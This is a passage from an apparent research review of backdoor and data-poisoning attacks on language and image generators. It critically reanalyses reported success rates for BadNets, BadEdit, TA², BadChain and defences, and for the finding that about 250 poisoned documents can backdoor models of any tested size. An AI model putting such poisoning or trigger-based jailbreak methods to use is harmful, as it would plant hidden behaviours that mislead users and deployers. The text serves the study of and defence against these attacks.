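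Jailbreaking is difficult to score because a clean model sometimes complies with harmful requests too. The clean Mistral model complied with 84% of them, and with 83% when they contained a trigger. After the BadNets attack, it complied with 90% of requests with the trigger and 58% without it. The trigger therefore raised the backdoored model's compliance by 32 points, but only to about seven points above the clean model's rate. The training data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, which would explain why the backdoored model complied less often than the clean one when the trigger was absent. A paper needs to report both the backdoored model's rate without the trigger and the clean model's rate, so that readers can separate the trigger's effect from what the attack adds to the original model's compliance.

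The clean-model rates may also come from very few prompts. For clean LLaMA-2-7B, the rates of 21.1% and 26.3% are consistent with 4 and 5 successes out of 19 prompts, while the backdoored models' rates are consistent with 99 prompts. With only 19 prompts, an observed rate of 26% could reflect a true rate from about 10% to 50%.

Success rates also depend on what counts as compliance. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which builds on the same benchmark, counts any response other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, so a confused or useless answer would count too.

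### Edited weights, altered activations and false reasoning

The benchmark's other three attacks need no poisoned training run. One of them, BadEdit, changes weights directly, using 13 to 23 examples. On the sentiment test, it succeeded at least 98% of the time with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. With LLaMA-3-8B, its success rate on one version of the test was 61%, compared with 48% without the trigger. By the formula above, the trigger changed about 24% of the answers it needed to change. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist this attack better, but their larger models were also newer and had been trained to follow instructions, so size may not be the reason.

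TA² adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, without changing the weights. Its success depends heavily on the form of the prompt. When LLaMA-2-13B wrote its own answer to a harmful request, it complied 25% of the time with the attack and 28% without it. When it only chose between two supplied answers, the rates were 98% with the attack and 25% without it. Li and colleagues describe the attack as ineffective at jailbreaking more capable models, but that holds only when the model writes its own answer.

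BadChain attacks models that solve problems step by step. The attacker adds worked examples to the prompt, and some of them contain a trigger and a false final step. For arithmetic, the false step multiplies the correct result by 2.1. Li and colleagues measure how often the false step appears and how often the model gives exactly the wrong answer that the attacker wants:

| Model | Correct answers, clean prompt | False step appears | Exact wrong answer |
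|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason better are more vulnerable. Weaker models also have more trouble reaching the exact wrong answer, because they must find the correct result and then multiply it. In the table, the rate of exact wrong answers never exceeds the clean model's accuracy. Even the weakest model was easy to attack by the looser measure.

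These results come from prompts in which all eight worked examples were false. With these prompts, LLaMA-3-70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. If the 0.9% refers to questions without the trigger, as the term "benign accuracy" implies, the model made the false step whether or not the trigger was there, so the attack did not depend on the trigger.

### Defences and temperature

Defences worked much better against backdoors that force refusals than against those that jailbreak the model. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words during generation, reduced refusals in LLaMA-2-7B from an average of 84% to 0.09%, but it reduced jailbreaking only to 42%. The clean model complied with about a quarter of harmful requests, so even a perfect defence might not reduce jailbreaking much below that level.

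The published table makes other defences against jailbreaking look more effective than they were. Its column for undefended models repeats the success rates for the fixed label, which average 96%, instead of giving the jailbreaking rates, which average 84%. The average was still 84% after further fine-tuning on harmless examples, so this defence had no overall effect.

Temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less probable words, resembles the choice of sampler in a diffusion model. Raising it to 3 as a defence cut refusals forced by the backdoor from 84% to 18%. But such a high temperature usually makes text incoherent, so the drop may come largely from broken output. The quality score reported with these results probably wouldn't reflect this. It is exactly the same with and without the defence, which suggests that it measures the model's predictions on existing text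 rather than the quality of its answers.

### A number of documents or a share of the data

In the jailbreaking tests, BadNets' success rate was 83% with 100 poisoned examples and rose only to 88% with 400. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked whether larger models need more poisoned examples.

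They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained three models for every combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

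The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest's. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would take more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest, a difference that matters to attackers who can only plant text on the web.

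Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rather than by a success rate. They compared outputs for 300 prompts with and without the trigger and treated an average increase of more than 50 as a success. The increases at the end of training exceeded 200. Like an average pixel error, this average doesn't show how many outputs were affected, since a few extremely garbled ones could raise it considerably.

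The three document counts are also too far apart to show that the required number is constant. If it had grown from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the same attacks would have failed and succeeded. Measurements during training are better evidence for a constant number. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

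A further experiment did measure a success rate, for a backdoor meant to switch the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its training, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, although more were needed when they were packed densely into each training step. They suggest that the number of separate updates also matters. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Such a test would expose the fault that Zhai and colleagues found in BadT2I, where part of a trigger phrase could activate the backdoor.

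BadDiffusion's error likewise depended more on how many altered images the model had been trained on, counting repeats, than on the poison rate. However, fine-tuning a diffusion model usually repeats the same altered images many times, so this count can be far larger than the number of images the attacker had to make.

More clean data probably matters little if none of it contradicts the backdoor. Ordinary text almost never contains a secret trigger, so training on it does not correct the model's response to that trigger. Nightshade's attack on the word "dog" is different because every real dog picture with a correct caption counteracts it, so the share of a concept's training examples that are poisoned should still matter.

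The fine-tuning experiments leave this question open. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. But for every poisoned example, they included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, and the extra data contained only harmless requests. Poisoned examples therefore still made up half of the harmful requests, even when their share of the whole dataset fell sharply.

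The experiments were also limited to simple targets and to models with at most 13 billion parameters. Clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiments therefore show that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

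### GANs, video and images made token by token

Backdoor attacks on image generators predate those on diffusion models. *BAAAN* (2020) introduced them for autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN turns a vector of random noise into an image in a single pass. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones.

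The attacker controls the training of both the autoencoder and the GAN. A trigger could make the autoencoder return the reverse of its input. In the GAN, a trigger in the noise vector produced images from a different distribution, much as TrojDiff later did with diffusion models. The researchers found a negligible difference in performance between the backdoored and clean models on ordinary inputs. Since a GAN generates an image in one pass, it has no equivalent of the sampler mismatch that weakened BadDiffusion.

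Research on video began much later. *BadVideo* (2025) reported that no earlier backdoor attack on text-to-video models was known. It notes that a video contains much more redundant information than a single image, which gives an attacker more places to hide a target. Success is also harder to score for video. If the target appears in five frames out of a hundred, the attack might count as a success or a failure depending on whether the scorer checks each frame or judges the whole clip.

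*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) extends backdoors to autoregressive image generators, which produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. It also covers unified models, which handle text and images in one sequence, and reports that a trigger's effect can spread between the two. This is similar to the picture triggers in *Under the Skin*, except that unified models can also produce images.

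### Rates with and without the trigger

For language and multimodal models, the main results compare as follows. The ranges for poisoned training cover five attacks on four models:

| Source | Generator and attack | Target | Scorer | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 14 multimodal models, text only | Jailbreaking | Benchmark's criteria | 59% to 92% | 0% to 74% |
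| Wang and colleagues | 14 multimodal models, text only | Fixed label | Benchmark's criteria | 99.5% to 100% | 41% to 90% |
| Li and colleagues | Language models, poisoned training | Refusal | Benchmark's criteria | 45% to 99% | 0% to 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Language models, poisoned training | Changed tone | Benchmark's criteria | 5% to 92% | 0% to 6% |
| Li and colleagues | Language models, poisoned training | Jailbreaking | Benchmark's criteria | 79% to 96% | 9% to 62% |
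| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B, TA², free answer | Jailbreaking | Benchmark's criteria | 25% | 28% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B, TA², choice of two | Jailbreaking | Benchmark's criteria | 98% | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-3-70B, BadChain | Wrong result in arithmetic | Exact answer | 84% | |
| Souly and colleagues | Models trained from scratch | Gibberish | Rise in perplexity | | |
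| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, continued training | Switch to German | Language of the output | About 100% | |
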